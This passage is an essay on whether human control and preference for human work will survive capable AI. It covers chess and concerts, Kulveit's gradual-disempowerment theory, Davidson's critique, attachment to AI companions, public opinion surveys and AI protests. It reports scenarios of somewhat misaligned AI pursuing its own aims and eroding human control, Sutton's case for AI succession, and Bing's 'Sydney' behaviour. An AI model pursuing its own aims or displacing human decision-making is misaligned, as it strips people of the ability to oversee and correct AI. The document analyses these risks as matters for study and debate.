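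However, people can prefer AI's advice without following it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity. Some first talked it over with ChatGPT and others with another person, and everybody knew which they were talking to. They preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind of conversation changed how much they gave.

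### Why people still watch chess

Chess is more popular than ever, although programs have long played better than any person. The website Chess.com had more than 200 million registered members by 2025. Far fewer people follow tournaments between programs. Like people who watch marathons, chess fans want to see what a person can do.

This preference has lasted even though AI is plainly better and almost free. It has not been tested against AI that nobody can detect, because players may not use programs during a game and organisers work hard to catch those who do. An anonymous player secretly using a program would ruin the contest even if the moves were beautiful.

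Most work is not a contest. A chess move has no use outside the game, but a patient has a scan to find out whether she has a tumour. Contests also support very few professionals, because millions of people can watch the same two players.

Even chess fans don't want people in every role. Many watch with an on-screen bar that shows which player is winning, according to a computer program, and they trust it over a grandmaster. Wimbledon replaced its line judges with an electronic system in 2025, and the crowds still came to see the players. So audiences can insist on human performers and still be happy for machines to do the judging.

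Demand for live performers is large, with a record 159 million people attending Live Nation's concerts in 2025. Fortune's *AI doesn't end scarcity, it relocates it* (2026) takes this as a sign that people spend more on human moments as machine-made output gets cheaper, but concerts could be booming for reasons unrelated to AI. Even a society where singers are paid very well could leave its courts and ministries to machines.

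### Cultures that no longer need people

All these preferences could change if, as Kulveit told Davidson, culture largely creates what people want. Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as evolving. Recipes, religions and political ideas compete to spread, some by helping the people who adopt them and others by exploiting their weaknesses. Until now both kinds have depended on people, which limited the harm they could do. A community badly damaged by its beliefs tended to lose out to other communities, and its beliefs usually disappeared with it. AI that can make and spread culture could remove this limit.

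Suppose a movement that is bad for its members has 1,000 of them. Each year 10 per cent leave or die and members recruit another 5 per cent, so the movement halves in about fourteen years. Now suppose AI systems recruit another 100 people a year. The movement then grows towards 2,000 members, the size at which its net loss of 5 per cent a year equals the 100 people AI recruits. It can now last without members healthy enough to keep it going, even though it still harms everyone who joins.

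A harmless early case began in 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved as a moody, defensive character called Sydney. Users shared the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in another company's model. People did most of the spreading, though, and AI companies now usually train their models not to behave that way. Kulveit and his co-authors call such learned defences cultural antibodies. They worry that AI will produce new dangers, such as very convincing propaganda or romantic partners, faster than societies can learn to resist them.

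The AI recruiters in the example need computers that somebody has to pay for, and Davidson relies on this in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He agrees that the old check on harmful cultures would disappear, and thinks this is one of the paper's best points. But he still expects people's spending, and their habit of copying whoever is flourishing, to keep culture favourable to them, and he notes that people have strong instincts against dying. One reader added that the French court tolerated Voltaire's hostile opinions because hardly anybody else was as witty. AI would make such wit common, and if it could be equally entertaining on behalf of any opinion, people who wanted to stay in charge might need to fund only a small share of what everyone reads.

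Copying successful people is a good defence against habits that quickly make someone miserable. It took decades to work against smoking, whose worst effects came late, and it may not work at all against a gradual loss of control. Someone who lets AI run her career and finances could do very well, and her neighbours would be sensible to copy her. Each of them could be better off even as their town lost the ability to decide anything without AI.

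Davidson then argued against himself and found a version he took more seriously. In it, many companies sell AI that partly pursues aims of its own, and anyone who wants to compete has to use it. People adopt beliefs that excuse what they are already doing. They decide that AI systems have a right to some of the economy, or stop caring about anything more than twenty years away. If an AI wants to fill the world with paperclips, they ask, "who am I to judge?" They prefer AI that plays down the problem, and they treat warnings as attacks on their status. People who see what is happening disapprove of AI companies and start fewer of them, so their share of the world's wealth shrinks.

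The story relies on somewhat misaligned AI, and even then Davidson thinks such a large cultural change is unlikely. One reason is that cultures often change because older people die, and he expects people to live much longer. A critic answered that old people usually lose their influence well before they die, as they stop working and fall out of touch. He thought AI would soon put nearly everybody in that position.

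### Attachment, sympathy and pride

Some of the attitudes in Davidson's story already exist. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users complained of losing a companion that the company restored the model for paying customers within days. People may also be bad at predicting how they will feel. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that emotional support from AI shifted people's preferences even when they had not chosen to receive it.

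Governments can discourage such attachments. China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. Beforehand, ByteDance and Alibaba prepared to disable custom agents with human-like characters, according to the South China Morning Post. Elsewhere, the people Jedlička expects to defend their AI companions could do so by voting.

They may also come to think that AI deserves rights, whatever the law says about AI personhood. Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming reported in 2024 that two thirds of 300 Americans thought ChatGPT might have at least some conscious experience, and frequent users were more likely to think so. A few people believe that AI should eventually take humanity's place. Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner who helped found reinforcement learning, argued in 2023 that people should prepare for this succession and not resist it. Davidson thinks this belief could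 serve as an excuse for people who risk everyone's future for their own status, though he thinks succession would be good if the AI were well aligned.

Religious leaders have objected on principle. Pope Francis told the leaders of the G7 countries in 2024 that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. The following year the Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* warned against presenting AI as a person and said it could only simulate human relationships. Humanists can make much the same argument without God, by saying that a person sent to prison is owed a judgement from someone who could understand what prison is like. These objections don't depend on AI making mistakes, so they could still apply if AI judged more accurately than people.

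Professional pride also favours keeping work human, though perhaps too late. Four in five designers in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment were at least moderately proud of their games, and most would pay for a personal link to keep or share. They also expected to beat the AI, the amateurs by 9 cents and the professionals by 17, but changed their minds as soon as they read the AI's idea for a game. Watching the AI work helped them make better games afterwards but left them slightly less proud of those games. People who are sure that AI cannot match them have little reason to organise against it, and by the time they learn otherwise, they may be less proud of their work.

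### Opinion and behaviour

In June 2026, 52 per cent of American adults said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, up from 37 per cent in 2021. Only 9 per cent were more excited than concerned. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 people, with a margin of error of 1.8 points. Nearly all of the rise came between 2022 and 2023, when the figure went from 38 to 52 per cent, and it has barely moved since. Americans seem no more worried about AI overall than they were three years ago, even though it has improved enormously. But they have become more worried about work. TechSpot (2026) reports that 71 per cent now expect AI to leave fewer jobs over the next twenty years, up from 64 per cent in 2024.

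They are also using chatbots more than ever, as Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found in another survey that June. Their concern may still be sincere. One person who gives up ChatGPT loses a useful tool and makes no difference to society. Similarly, one driver who slows down does little for road safety, but may still vote for a lower speed limit. Surveys may therefore be a poor guide to what people will buy but a better guide to which laws they would accept.

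Few people have gone as far as protesting. About 300 joined a march past the London offices of AI companies in February 2026, the largest AI protest Britain had seen, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. The marchers' worries ranged from human extinction to jobs and art, and one of the groups behind the march wanted citizens' assemblies with legal power over how AI develops. In November, hundreds marched through London again to demand a pause in advanced AI development, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*. Interest can rise quickly after bad news. According to a press report reposted by Formosa Deportiva, the campaign group PauseAI was getting about 100 volunteers per week after the attack on Hugging Face, and got 681 in the week that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone.

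Coxon gave up his job over his beliefs. Most of the roughly 1,200 AI company employees who signed the July statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, presumably kept building AI. *Pacing the Frontier* said that no company could easily slow down alone, so this was consistent with what they had signed.
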